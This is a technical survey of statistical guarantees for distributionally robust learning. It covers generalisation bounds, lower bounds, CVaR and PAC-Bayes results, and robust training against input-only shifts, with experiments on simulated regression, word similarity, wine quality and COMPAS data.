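To prove the bound, we pick parameter vectors one at a time, each more than ε/G from all those already picked, until no such vector remains. The chosen vectors form an ε-cover. Balls of radius ε/(2G) around them do not overlap, and all fit inside a set of diameter D + ε/G. That set's volume is at most that of a ball with the same diameter, and dividing this by the volume of one small ball gives the bound.

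If some model has losses of at most M₀, all losses in the class are at most M = GD + M₀. A cover at distance 10Mε_t then needs at most n^{d/2} models, which adds (d/2) log n to t. For d of at least 2, the result is slightly stronger than the bound the paper states. With probability at least 1 − 2e^{−t}, the excess worst-case risk is at most

60 r_n c_k² M · max(c_k/(c_k − 1), 2) · (1/k + √(t + 2d log(2n))).

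For d = 100, k = 2, ρ = 4.5 and 95% confidence, this is

1200M (0.5 + √(3.69 + 200 log(2n))) / √n.

It falls below M, the range of the loss, only at about 6.8 billion examples. With fewer, it gives no information.

Much of this number comes from loose constants in Theorem 2. The table also shows the result of a tighter version of the same proof, which uses a finer grid for η, the range M in the concentration step, and a cover at distance 0.03M.

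| Parameters d | Examples needed, stated bound | Examples needed, tighter proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 640 million | 50,000 |
| 100 | 6.8 billion | 370,000 |
| 1 million | 95 trillion | 3.3 billion |
| 1 billion | 115,000 trillion | 3.3 trillion |

For a large model, even the tighter proof needs about 3,300 independent examples per parameter to bring the bound down to M. Reducing it to a tenth of M takes more than a hundred times as many. Large neural networks are rarely trained on anywhere near that many examples, so a covering argument based on the parameter count provides neither a certificate nor an optimality guarantee for them. The Lipschitz constant is also a problem, because it can grow with the product of the layers' weights.

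A large network may nevertheless perform well on shifted populations. The number of parameters is only a crude upper limit on how much the losses in a class can vary. A modeller can still get a certificate by applying the bound for a single model to held-out examples.

### Choosing the radius on the same data

Suppose the modeller trains models with J different radii and uses the same data to choose among them. If she fixes in advance the ball for which she wants a certificate, the uniform bound for that ball needs no correction for this choice, because it holds for every model in the class and all J models belong to the class.

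If the data also determine the ball, the bound must hold for all J balls at once. The failure probability is then J times as large, and bringing it back to its original level adds log J to t, or about 3 when J = 20. In the example with 100 parameters, the quantity under the square root is about 4,700 at the point where the bound reaches M, so adding 3 makes almost no difference. On a held-out sample of a million examples, the same addition raises the one-model bound by about 4%.

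The same holds for pairs (k, ρ), with the rate and constant of the chosen pair. A radius between two candidates needs no separate term. The worst-case risk never falls as the radius grows, so a bound at the next larger candidate also holds for that radius.

### The least data that any method needs

The upper bounds leave open whether a better learning method could avoid the slow rates for k below 2. Duchi and Namkoong rule this out in Theorem 6, using the loss ℓ(θ; X) = θX with θ between −M and M and X between −1 and 1. For any method and any large enough n, some population makes the expected excess worst-case risk at least of the order of the larger of

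(M/k*) √((1 − p_k)/(p_k n)) and M (k(k − 1)ρ)^{1/k} n^{−1/k*}.

As before, p_k is the size of the smallest subpopulations that the ball is guaranteed to cover. The first expression applies only when p_k is below one half.

The proof of the first expression uses two populations that look alike but require different models. When k = 2 and ρ = 4.5, p_k equals 10%. Let X be 0.0025 for a small group and −1 for everyone else. The group makes up 10.1% of population A and 9.9% of population B.

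In population A, the ball contains a shift in which everyone has X = 0.0025, so every positive θ has a positive worst-case loss. Every negative θ also has a positive worst-case loss, because of shifts towards X = −1. The best choice is therefore θ = 0, with a worst-case risk of 0. In population B, the group's share can rise only to 99.5%, so the largest possible mean of X is about −0.0025. The best choice is θ = M, with a worst-case risk of about −0.0025M.

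A sample of 10,000 contains about 1,010 members of the group under A and 990 under B, with a standard deviation of 30, so the count does not reliably distinguish the two populations. Choosing θ = 0 gives an excess loss of 0.0025M in population B, choosing θ = M gives the same excess loss in population A, and θ = M/2 gives half as much in both.

The second expression comes from a rare event that may not appear in the sample, as in the lower bound for estimating a single model's risk. Together, the two expressions match the upper bound's rate in n up to logarithmic factors.

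The upper bound grows like √(d log n), where d is the number of parameters. The lower bound uses a class with one parameter, so it doesn't match this dependence on d. Duchi and Namkoong list the right dependence as an open problem.

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) improves the upper bound's dependence on ρ. Its error bound grows like √ρ for large ρ, in line with the lower bound, whereas the bound in Corollary 1 grows like ρ. The paper uses a sup-norm cover for a class of policies, which are rules for deciding whom to treat. Its proof treats the empirical worst-case objective as a function of the n scores. The objective's sensitivity to the scores is the Euclidean length of the worst-case weight vector. For chi-square this length is at most √((1 + 2ρ)/n), so a concentration inequality applies without a grid over η.

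### A fixed population and a growing sample

For one fixed population, the robust estimator often converges faster than the rate in the lower bounds. Duchi and Namkoong first show that it is consistent for convex losses. If the average loss tends to infinity as ‖θ‖ does and certain moments are finite, the estimate approaches the set of best models as n grows.

Theorem 11 adds that the error θ̂ − θ* shrinks like 1/√n and that √n(θ̂ − θ*) has a normal distribution in the limit. Its assumptions are stronger:

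- The function f grows at least as fast as t^k for some k > 1.
- The loss at θ* has a finite moment of order 2k*, which means the fourth moment at k = 2 and the sixth at k = 1.5.
- Near θ*, the loss is differentiable and Lipschitz in θ. The Lipschitz constant may vary between examples but also needs a finite moment of order 2k*.
- The dual objective has a unique minimum in θ, η and the multiplier λ. It is twice continuously differentiable there, with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives.
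- Some losses at θ* exceed the optimal threshold η*.

Under these conditions, the excess worst-case risk shrinks like 1/n, because the risk is flat to first order at its minimum. The estimate of the worst-case risk itself still has an error of order 1/√n, so the certificate does not improve at the faster rate.

The covariance printed in the theorem appears to omit the effect of errors in estimating the dual variables λ and η. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the dual objective in (θ, λ, η), and let C be the covariance of the objective's gradient for one example. Standard theory gives the limiting covariance of the estimate θ̂ as the θ block of H⁻¹CH⁻¹. The θ part of the gradient is L*(Z)∇ℓ(θ*; Z), where L* is the likelihood ratio of the worst population. The printed formula uses only the covariance of this part, multiplied on each side by the θ block of H⁻¹. This is correct when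 H has no cross terms between θ and the dual variables. Otherwise, a confidence region should use the full formula.

The assumptions matter even in simple cases. In the two-group example with absolute loss and ρ ≈ 0.89, every θ between −1 and 0 has the same worst-case risk, so the estimate is likely to jump between −1 and 0 depending on whether the sample contains slightly more or less than 10% minority users. The worst-case risk of the chosen model still converges to the best value, but the model does not converge.

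### Why a norm is harder to bound than an average

Duchi and Namkoong left open whether Rademacher averages could replace covering numbers. A Rademacher average measures how well a class can fit noise. To compute it, we assign a random sign to each training example, find the model whose losses correlate best with the signs, and average that correlation over many assignments. It can be small even for a class with a huge or infinite covering number, such as threshold classifiers.

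Standard Rademacher bounds control averages, but the dual formula for finite k contains a norm, the k*-th root of an average. Bounding the average and then taking the root gives a slower rate. If the excess losses are at most 1, the sample average of their k*-th powers typically has an error of order 1/√n. When the true average is near 0, taking the root can turn an error of δ into δ^{1/k*}. The resulting rate is n^{−1/(2k*)}. At k = 2 this is n^{−1/4}, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times at a rate of 1/√n.

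This calculation is pessimistic because it uses the general 1/√n sampling error even when the average of the k*-th powers is near 0, where the error is smaller. With k = 2, a million examples and a true average of 0.0001, the standard deviation of the sample average is at most 0.00001, so its root, about 0.01, varies by about 0.0005. Taking the root of the general 1/√n error gives 0.032 instead. Theorem 2 keeps the faster rate by applying the concentration inequality directly to the norm.

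The other form of the dual, with the extra multiplier λ, has the same difficulty. For a fixed λ it is an ordinary average, but its sensitivity to the losses grows like 1/λ, and the best λ can be arbitrarily close to 0. Keeping λ above some λ₀ limits the sensitivity but adds an error proportional to λ₀. At k = 2, choosing λ₀ to balance the two effects again gives a bound of order n^{−1/4}.

### Rademacher bounds for CVaR

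The problem disappears for CVaR, where k* = 1 and the dual contains no root. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, prove a Rademacher bound for a family of risks of the form inf_η {η + E_P[φ(ℓ − η)]}, where φ is convex and nondecreasing. This family includes CVaR and the entropic risk. If the losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true and empirical risks of every model differ by at most

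S · (2·Rad_n + M(2 + √(log(2/δ)))/√n),

where S is the largest slope of φ and Rad_n is the expected Rademacher average of the losses. The excess risk of the model that minimises the empirical risk is at most twice this.

The proof uses the contraction principle, by which applying a function with slope at most S multiplies the Rademacher average by at most S. Including the threshold η as an extra parameter adds only a term of order M/√n. For many common classes, Rad_n is also of order 1/√n, which gives the usual rate.

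For CVaR, S is 1/α. Under this bound, protecting groups half as large requires four times as much data, although the number of examples from the smallest group in a given dataset only halves. With α = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, the second term alone is 0.12M at 95% confidence. A bound that grew like 1/√α would be about a third of this.

For balls based on optimal transport, *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) uses covering numbers at many scales to bound Rademacher averages.

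### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the logarithm of the covering number with the KL divergence from a prior distribution over models to a posterior distribution. The modeller chooses the prior before seeing the data, and training produces the posterior. The divergence is small if training only slightly changes the odds of different models, however many parameters they have.

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, prove such a bound for losses between 0 and 1. Let Ĉ be the empirical CVaR of the loss averaged over the posterior, and let K be the KL divergence plus log(⌈log₂(n/α)⌉/δ). With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the posterior average of the true CVaR is at most

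Ĉ + √(27ĈK/(5αn)) + 27K/(5αn) + a smaller term of order Ĉ√(log(log n/δ)/(αn)).

In this bound, apart from logarithms, n appears only in αn, the expected number of examples in a group of proportion α. The bound also tightens when the model does well on its worst examples, because Ĉ is inside the square root. With α = 0.1, 100,000 examples, a KL divergence of 100 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.16 if Ĉ = 0.05 and 0.06 if Ĉ = 0.

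The proof multiplies each model's loss by the likelihood ratio of that model's worst subpopulation, so that the expected value of the product equals the model's CVaR. On the sample, these ratios average to nearly 1, so the sample average of the product can exceed the empirical CVaR only slightly. Mhammedi and colleagues also extend their concentration results to unbounded losses with sufficiently light tails.

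This guarantee applies to the average over randomly drawn models, but a modeller usually deploys only one. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, prove bounds for a single model drawn from the posterior. They take the worst case over distributions in an f-divergence ball whose likelihood ratios never exceed 1/α.

If the data come in known groups, of which group A has m_A examples, their bound on the error for losses between 0 and 1 is the square root of the average over groups of

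(complexity + log(2 · number of groups · √m_A / δ)) / (2α m_A).

The complexity term is the logarithm of the ratio of the drawn model's posterior probability to its prior probability, or 0 if the logarithm is negative. When the groups are weighted by their shares of the data, the average of 1/m_A is the number of groups divided by the total sample size. Having many groups then loosens the bound, but how rare each group is has little effect.

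When the groups are not known, the paper's result bounds only the difference between the empirical worst-case risk and its average over repeated samples. That average is no higher than the true worst-case risk, so a certificate for shifted populations would also need a bound on the gap between the two.

Atbir and colleagues report informative bounds for neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on four small, imbalanced datasets. They used half of the training data to learn the prior and the other half to learn the posterior and compute the bound. They trained the posterior for ten epochs with a learning rate of 10^{−8}, which can hardly have changed the weights. The complexity term was therefore probably tiny, which makes the result close to a bound from held-out data. The bounds were tightest for α near 1, which gives the least protection, so a modeller can't use the bound alone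 to choose α.

### Unbounded losses

All the main bounds so far assume a limit M on the loss. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replace it with a limit V on a moment of order 1 + s, where s is between 0 and 1. They measure the size of the class by its pseudo-dimension d, which extends the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of classifiers to real-valued functions and can be finite when no finite sup-norm cover exists. Their bound on the excess CVaR of the empirical minimiser is of order

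(1/α) V^{1/(1+s)} ((d log n + log(1/δ))/n)^{s/(1+s)}.

With a finite variance (s = 1), this gives the usual 1/√n rate up to logarithmic factors. At s = 0.5 the rate is n^{−1/3}, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on α, V and n. In a version for dependent data, n/log n replaces n.

The logarithmic dependence on δ understates the excess risk when δ is very small. Suppose a good model has an enormous loss with probability δ/n. With probability about δ, that loss appears in the sample and makes another model look better. The excess risk can then be of order δ^{−1/(1+s)} n^{−s/(1+s)}, which grows much faster than a power of log(1/δ) as δ falls. Mulumudi and colleagues themselves show that one observation can, with only polynomially small probability, change which model the method selects.

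The truncated estimator avoids this failure by capping losses at (Vn)^{1/(1+s)}. Its excess CVaR is at most 4/α times the Rademacher average of the losses, plus a term of order n^{−s/(1+s)}/α that depends only logarithmically on δ. The cap rises with n, so the bias from capping goes to zero.

### Bounds that depend only on the best model

In some settings, the robust objective can remove the need for a uniform bound over models. Zeng (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses the ball to represent uncertainty about P. Suppose that the ball contains P, and write R_ball(θ) for the largest expected loss of θ over it. If θ̂ minimises R_ball and θ* has the lowest average loss on P, then

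E_P[ℓ(θ̂; Z)] ≤ R_ball(θ̂) ≤ R_ball(θ*).

The excess average loss of θ̂ is therefore at most R_ball(θ*) − E_P[ℓ(θ*; Z)], which involves only the losses of θ*. Adding models to the class cannot worsen this bound if θ* remains the best one. Zeng derives bounds of this kind for balls defined by Wasserstein distance, f-divergences and maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between distributions.

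The argument works only if the ball contains P, or a close substitute for it. An f-divergence ball around the sample cannot contain a continuous population, so the ball must have a different centre, such as a smoothed version of the sample. The guarantee covers only the average loss on P. Extending it to shifted populations requires a ball around the sample that contains the whole ball around P, so its radius must be large enough for both the sampling error and the shift.

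## Guarantees when only the inputs shift

Joint robust training guards against changes in the labels as well as the inputs, which is often too cautious. For example, when people label images by looking at them, a new population may contain different images, but people should still label any given image the same way. Duchi and Namkoong suggested a variant that protects only against shifts in the inputs, and Duchi and colleagues then developed one, published in *Operations Research* in 2023.

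*Learning models with uniform performance through distributionally robust optimisation* assumes that the inputs include a hidden subpopulation of proportion at least α_0. Given the input, the label has the same distribution in this subpopulation as in the rest. The modeller doesn't know which subpopulation it is, so she wants a low expected loss on every one that is at least that large.

### The worst subpopulation of inputs

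The conditional risk of a model at an input x is its expected loss there, averaged over the randomness of the label:

μ_θ(x) = E[ℓ(θ; (X, Y)) | X = x].

A subpopulation of inputs with proportion at least α_0 has a likelihood ratio L(X) that depends only on the input and never exceeds 1/α_0. Because L(X) is constant once X is fixed, E_P[L(X)ℓ] = E_P[L(X)μ_θ(X)]. The largest expected loss over these subpopulations is therefore the CVaR of the conditional risk:

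R_X(θ) = inf_η { (1/α_0) E[(μ_θ(X) − η)_+] + η }.

Marginal robust training minimises R_X(θ), while joint robust training minimises the CVaR of the loss itself. The joint value is never smaller, and Jensen's inequality shows that the gap comes from randomness in the label:

(μ_θ(X) − η)_+ ≤ E[(ℓ − η)_+ | X],

with equality only at inputs where the loss always falls on the same side of η.

The gap can be large. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, at random, and a classifier always predicts the correct label. Its conditional risk is 0.1 at every input, so the marginal worst-case risk is 0.1 for any α_0. At α_0 = 0.1, the joint worst-case risk is 1, because the worst tenth of the examples are the mislabelled ones.

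Unlike joint training with 0–1 loss, marginal training can also select a different classifier from ERM. Suppose classifier A errs with probability 12% at every input, while B errs with probability 5% on 90% of inputs and 50% on the other 10%. B has the lower overall error rate, 9.5%, so ERM and joint training both select it. At α_0 = 0.1, the marginal worst-case risk is 50% for B and 12% for A, so marginal training selects A.

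### Joint training on noisy labels

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional regression. Inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 for a 15% minority and between 0 and 1 for the majority. The label is |X|, with standard normal noise added for the majority. The model predicts θX, and the loss is the absolute error. The best θ is −1 for the minority and 1 for the majority.

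The paper describes θ = 1 as the ERM solution and a θ near 0 as having the best uniform performance. Numerical solutions for the stated population are less extreme, as shown here for α_0 = 0.15.

| Training | θ | Minority loss | Majority loss | Marginal worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Joint | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Marginal | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

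Joint training moves θ away from the minority and does slightly worse than ERM on the worst inputs. At the joint solution, the minority makes up about 15% of the worst 15% of examples, no more than its share of the population. The rest are mostly majority examples with unusually large noise, which no choice of θ can remove.

The joint risk is also a poor certificate here. It is 1.86 for the joint solution, but shifting the inputs alone cannot raise that model's loss above 1.06. Marginal training ignores the noise and does best on the worst inputs, though it beats ERM by only about 4%.

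### Repeated labels

Computing R_X(θ) requires the conditional risk at each input, but a typical dataset has only one label per input. The observed loss is an unbiased estimate of the conditional risk. However, using it in the CVaR formula gives the joint risk, because a high loss from a noisy label then counts the same as a high conditional risk.

If she can collect m labels for each of n inputs, she can average the m losses at each input before computing the CVaR. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and M, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error is at most

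C (M/α_0) √((1 + log(1/γ)) / min{m, n})

with probability at least 1 − γ, where C is a constant. The number of inputs and the number of labels per input both limit the accuracy. With a fixed budget of N labels, the bound is lowest at m = n = √N, where it shrinks like N^{−1/4}.

For the classifier with 10% label noise, the true value at α_0 = 0.1 is 0.1. Even with unlimited inputs, the estimate is 1 with one label per input, about 0.28 with ten and about 0.16 with a hundred. The estimate is too high because the worst tenth of inputs in the data are those that happened to get more wrong labels.

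Repeated labels are feasible when annotators label text or images, but not when each input describes a unique person whose outcome happens once.

A method can define its target by shifts in the inputs and still face the problem of single labels. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* defines its target this way, but its sample objective puts a free weight on each person's score, which includes the noise in that person's outcome. When outcomes are noisy, such an objective approaches the joint worst case of the scores as the sample grows, so the paper's n^{−1/2} rate does not show that it solves the problem.

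### Smooth reweighting

Without repeated labels, Duchi and colleagues avoid estimating the conditional risk directly. They use the identity

E[(μ_θ(X) − η)_+] = sup { E[h(X)(ℓ(θ; (X, Y)) − η)] : 0 ≤ h(x) ≤ 1 }.

The best h equals 1 where the conditional risk exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side contains only the observed loss, so a sample average can replace the expectation. But if all n inputs are different, an unrestricted h can take any value on each example, and the result is joint training again.

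The remedy is to let h change only gradually with x, so that it can't put a high weight on one example without also raising the weights of its neighbours. If the neighbours have low losses, this raises the weighted average loss only a little. If the whole neighbourhood has high losses, the conditional risk is probably high there.

The smoothness requirement conflicts with the CVaR formula, in which the best h jumps from 0 to 1. The method therefore replaces the average of (μ_θ − η)_+ with a larger quantity, its L^p norm for some p between 1 and 2:

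E[(μ_θ(X) − η)_+] ≤ (E[(μ_θ(X) − η)_+^p])^{1/p}.

The best reweighting for this norm is proportional to (μ_θ(x) − η)_+^{p−1}, which has no jump. If the conditional risk changes by at most L‖x − x′‖ between any two inputs x and x′, the reweighting is Hölder continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times ‖x − x′‖^{p−1}. At p = 2, it is proportional to the excess conditional risk, (μ_θ(x) − η)_+.

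The norm makes the objective considerably more cautious than CVaR. By the dual formula for f-divergences, the objective

inf_η { (1/α_0)(E[(μ_θ(X) − η)_+^p])^{1/p} + η }

is the worst-case risk over a ball of input distributions that covers subpopulations of proportion α_0^p. At p = 2 and α_0 = 0.1, it protects groups as small as 1%. A factor of α_0^{−1/p} in place of 1/α_0 would already cover every group of proportion α_0. In the example, that factor is about 3.2 instead of 10. Reducing p towards 1 brings the objective closer to CVaR, but lets h change more abruptly.

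Duchi and colleagues also tried restricting h to smooth functions with values between 0 and 1. This gives a lower bound on the marginal worst-case risk, so it protects only subpopulations whose density relative to P is smooth enough. They chose the L^p version because it performed best in simulations, particularly when the test group was smaller than the α_0 used in training.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) restricts h differently, limiting the reweighting to simple functions of the features, which cannot single out scattered mislabelled examples.

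### Moving loss between neighbours

The best h for the norm can still be steep, because its denominator is a power of the norm and h becomes steeper as the norm approaches 0. The method therefore adds another parameter, a floor ε, which reduces accuracy when the norm is below ε^{q−1}, where q = p/(p − 1).

At p = 2, the empirical objective for given θ and η is the maximum of (1/n) Σ h_i(ℓ_i − η) over non-negative weights h_i that satisfy (1/n) Σ h_i² ≤ 1 and

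|h_i − h_j| ≤ (L/ε)‖X_i − X_j‖ for all i and j.

Its dual is a minimum over non-negative variables B_ij, one for each ordered pair of examples:

( (1/n) Σ_i (ℓ_i − (1/n) Σ_j (B_ij − B_ji) − η)_+² )^{1/2} + (L/(εn²)) Σ_{i,j} ‖X_i − X_j‖ B_ij.

The variable B_ij represents loss moved from example i to example j, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them. The first term is the norm of the excess losses after these transfers.

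Suppose two examples have losses 4 and 0, and η = 0. Without transfers, the norm is √8 ≈ 2.83. If the inputs are so close that (L/ε)‖X_1 − X_2‖ = 0.1, moving almost half of the loss to the neighbour reduces the objective to about 2.1. If both examples had loss 4, transfers could not reduce the objective below 4. An isolated high loss therefore counts for less than several high losses close together.

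The ratio L/ε determines how far the loss can spread. At L/ε = 0, transfers carry no penalty, all losses become equal and the method reduces to ERM. As L/ε tends to infinity, the penalty becomes too large for transfers and the method becomes joint training with the same p.

To train the model, the modeller replaces the norm with the maximum of ε and this dual value, multiplies by 1/α_0, adds η and minimises over θ, η and B. The problem is convex if the loss is convex in θ, but it has n² transfer variables, or 100 million for 10,000 examples.

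### The rate for the trained model

Theorem 2 of the paper bounds the marginal worst-case risk of the trained model θ̂. It assumes that:

- all losses lie between 0 and M;
- for every θ, the loss is L-Lipschitz in the example (x, y), and the conditional risk is L-Lipschitz in x;
- the inputs have d > 1 coordinates, and the inputs and labels lie in sets whose diameters sum to at most R.

Write R_p* for the smallest value of the L^p objective over the class, with η between 0 and M. For any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − c_1 exp(−c_2 n min{t^{(d+1)/(p−1)}, t²}),

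R_X(θ̂) ≤ R_p* + ε^{q−1}/α_0 + 2B_ε t/α_0.

The constants c_1 and c_2 depend on M, d and p. The factor B_ε grows like ε^{−q} as ε falls. For fixed ε, choosing t of order n^{−(p−1)/(d+1)} keeps the probability high, so the last term shrinks at that rate.

For every permitted h, every θ and every η, the function h(x)(ℓ(θ; (x, y)) − η) is Hölder continuous with a known constant. The Wasserstein distance of order p − 1 between the sample and population distributions is the largest difference between the sample and population averages of any Hölder continuous function with constant 1. One bound on this distance therefore controls the error for all models and reweightings at once, so the proof doesn't use a covering number.

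The bound depends on the number of inputs, d, but not on the number of parameters. An example (x, y) has d + 1 coordinates, and n points in a region of that dimension leave gaps of order n^{−1/(d+1)}. A smooth function can take different values in the gaps without affecting the sample average. At p = 2, halving the bound's last term takes 8 times as much data with two inputs and 2,048 times as much with ten.

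The bias ε^{q−1}/α_0 does not shrink with n when ε is fixed. To remove it, the modeller must let ε fall, which makes B_ε grow. Ignoring constants, the total error is

ε^{q−1} + ε^{−q} n^{−(p−1)/(d+1)}.

The two terms balance when ε^{2q−1} = n^{−(p−1)/(d+1)}. Since q − 1 = 1/(p − 1) and 2q − 1 = (p + 1)/(p − 1), the resulting rate is

n^{−(p−1)/((p+1)(d+1))}.

At p = 2, this rate is the cube root of the rate for fixed ε. Halving the error then takes 512 times as much data with two inputs and more than 8 billion times as much with ten. The limit is still R_p*, which can exceed the lowest marginal worst-case risk in the class.

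The constants make the bound even weaker. With p = 2, M = R = L = 1, α_0 = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bias is 0.1 and B_ε is about 20,600, so t must be below 0.0000025 for the last term to fall below 1. With only two inputs, this requires about 10^17 examples, before allowing for c_1 and c_2.

### An upper bound at a faster rate

A certificate needs only an upper bound on the worst-case risk, which is easier to prove. At p = 2, Proposition 3 states that for a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − 2γ, the true norm of (μ_θ − η)_+ is at most

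max { ε, (1 + τ_n) · (empirical value) + (c_1M²/ε) √(log(1/γ)/n) }

for every η between 0 and M. Here c_1 and c_2 are new constants, τ_n = (c_2M²/ε²) √(log(1/γ)/n), and the empirical value uses a slightly smaller L.

The empirical objective is a maximum over all permitted reweightings h. We can show that it isn't too low by checking only the best h for the population, which is fixed once θ and η are. The sample average under this h converges at the usual n^{−1/2} rate in any dimension. But showing that the objective isn't too high requires bounding the error for every permitted h, including those that fit the noise in the sample.

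For fixed ε, the sampling terms are of order n^{−1/2}, but the bound never falls below ε. When the true norm is close to ε, both sampling terms are of order 1/(ε√n). Setting ε equal to 1/(ε√n) gives ε of order n^{−1/4}, so the overall error is also of that order.

Duchi and colleagues suggest that this faster bound may explain why the method performs well in high dimensions despite the slow rate in Theorem 2. The bound doesn't guarantee optimality, since an objective can be a valid upper bound and still be far too high, as the joint risk often is. The bound also requires a valid Lipschitz constant for the conditional risk. In practice the modeller chooses L/ε by validation, which doesn't establish that the constant is large enough.

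### Unmeasured causes of the label

The label's distribution given the input may differ between groups because of variables the data do not record. Duchi and colleagues give the example of using the type of crime to predict whether someone will reoffend. If income and location also predict reoffending and vary with race, people convicted of the same crime may have different risks in different racial groups.

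They call the unmeasured variable C and assume that it changes the conditional risk by at most δ:

|E[ℓ | X, C] − E[ℓ | X]| ≤ δ.

The new target is the worst-case risk over subpopulations of (X, C) with proportion at least α_0. It is at most R_X(θ) + δ, because knowing C can raise the conditional risk by no more than δ anywhere. However, minimising this bound selects the same model as minimising R_X(θ), since δ is a constant.

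The paper instead lets the reweighting depend partly on C, by adding a function f(X, C) of size at most δ^{p−1} to the smooth function h(X). In the dual at p = 2, this adds a constant 2δ/ε to the coefficient of each B_ij, however close the two examples are. The method reduces to marginal training at δ = 0 and approaches joint training as δ grows. Proposition 4 extends the upper bound of order n^{−1/4} to this case.

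In a simulation with an unmeasured variable C, training with a larger δ gave lower worst-case losses when C's influence was stronger. ERM and joint training did worse. δ cannot be determined from the data without measurements of C, so the method is best suited to checking how much the result changes across plausible values of δ.

### Experiments with marginal training

In the 2020 preprint and its revision, Duchi and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on three real datasets, mostly with p = 2. The datasets were small and the models were simple.

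The main simulation added irrelevant inputs to the one-dimensional regression, for totals of 1, 10 and 50 inputs. The models were trained with α_0 = 0.3 and tested on the worst 5% of inputs by loss. With 1 or 10 inputs, marginal training did substantially better than ERM and joint training from about 500 examples. With 50 inputs, it converged more slowly and did worse than joint training at the smallest sample size, 100, but it beat both methods beyond 1,000 examples.

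This is much better than one would expect from a rate of n^{−1/51}. However, the researchers tuned L/ε for marginal training on a held-out set of 1,000 inputs with 100 labels each, which provided information about the conditional risk that a modeller would rarely have. In a separate check, marginal training beat joint training over several orders of magnitude of L/ε, so precise tuning may not be essential.

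The word-similarity experiment used pairs of words that 13 people had rated from 0 to 10. The models were trained on 1,989 individual ratings and tested against the average rating for each pair. All methods had a low average error, but ERM's predictions were nearly random on the worst 5% or so of pairs. Joint training cut that error by almost half, and marginal training reduced it further. This is the most direct real-data test of the method, because averaging the ratings removes most of the label noise.

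In the wine experiment, models were trained to predict quality scores on 1,500 red wines and tested on white wines. White wines are not a subpopulation of red ones, and their chemistry probably differs, so the theorem does not apply. Marginal training still had a lower loss than ERM and joint training, both on white wines as a whole and on their worst subgroups, for L/ε between 0.1 and 300.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained linear classifiers with α_0 = 0.4 to predict reoffending, using the COMPAS dataset of people convicted of crimes in the US. They measured 0–1 error. For each of seven yes/no attributes, they took the error on the worse of the two groups and averaged it over 100 random train/test splits. The table gives ERM's error in percent and the change in percentage points under other methods.

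| Attribute | ERM error | Joint, p = 2 | Joint, p = 1 | Marginal, L = 0.01 | Marginal, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +10.0 | +5.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | +7.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
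| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Joint training with p = 2 raised the worst-group error by 4 to 11 points, close to the level of guessing. *DORO* (2021) also found joint training unstable on COMPAS and traced the problem to outliers. Marginal training with L = 0.001 lowered the error by 1.1 to 2.6 points for six attributes but did not help for "Young", where ERM's error was highest.

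The gains were small, and larger for the smaller of the two L values. Since L = 0 gives ERM, the best results came from a method close to ERM. COMPAS therefore provides stronger evidence against joint training on noisy labels than for choosing marginal training over ERM.

### Evaluating a model that already exists

Estimating the worst-case risk of a trained model is easier than training a model to minimise it. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, extend a 2021 conference paper on this problem. The modeller chooses attributes Z, such as age and race, and their method estimates the CVaR of the conditional risk μ(Z) = E[ℓ | Z]. This is the marginal worst-case risk if Z is the whole input, and the joint worst-case risk if Z also includes the label.

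Their method uses data that played no part in training the model. The modeller divides it into folds and, for each fold in turn, takes these steps:

1. On the other folds, fit a regression μ̂ that predicts the model's loss from Z, using any machine-learning method.
2. Compute the CVaR of the predictions μ̂(Z) on the current fold.
3. Add a correction, the average of τ̂(Z)(ℓ − μ̂(Z)), where τ̂ is 1/α for attributes in the worst predicted fraction α and 0 for the rest.

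The final estimate is the average over the folds. The correction in the third step replaces predicted losses with observed ones. If the predicted worst group makes up exactly a fraction α of a fold, the estimate for that fold is the average observed loss in the group.

This is why a mediocre regression can be good enough. An error in μ̂ affects the estimate only by putting some people in the wrong group. Those people have conditional risks close to the threshold, so swapping them changes the average very little. If μ̂ is off by at most e, the share of people it misplaces and the effect of each mistake are both of order e, so the resulting error is of order e². Without the correction, which the 2021 version lacked, an error of e in μ̂ could change the result by order e.

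Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate has an error of order n^{−1/2} and is normally distributed in the limit, which gives confidence intervals. They assume that the loss has a finite second moment, that its variance given Z is bounded, and that μ̂ converges to μ faster than n^{−1/3} everywhere. The conditional risk must also have a positive density at its 1 − α quantile, which fails if Z takes only a few values, such as age groups.

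The n^{−1/3} condition is demanding when Z has many dimensions, even though the dimension no longer appears in the final rate. In standard nonparametric regression, a function of d variables with s derivatives can be estimated at a rate of about n^{−s/(2s+d)}, which is faster than n^{−1/3} only if s exceeds d.

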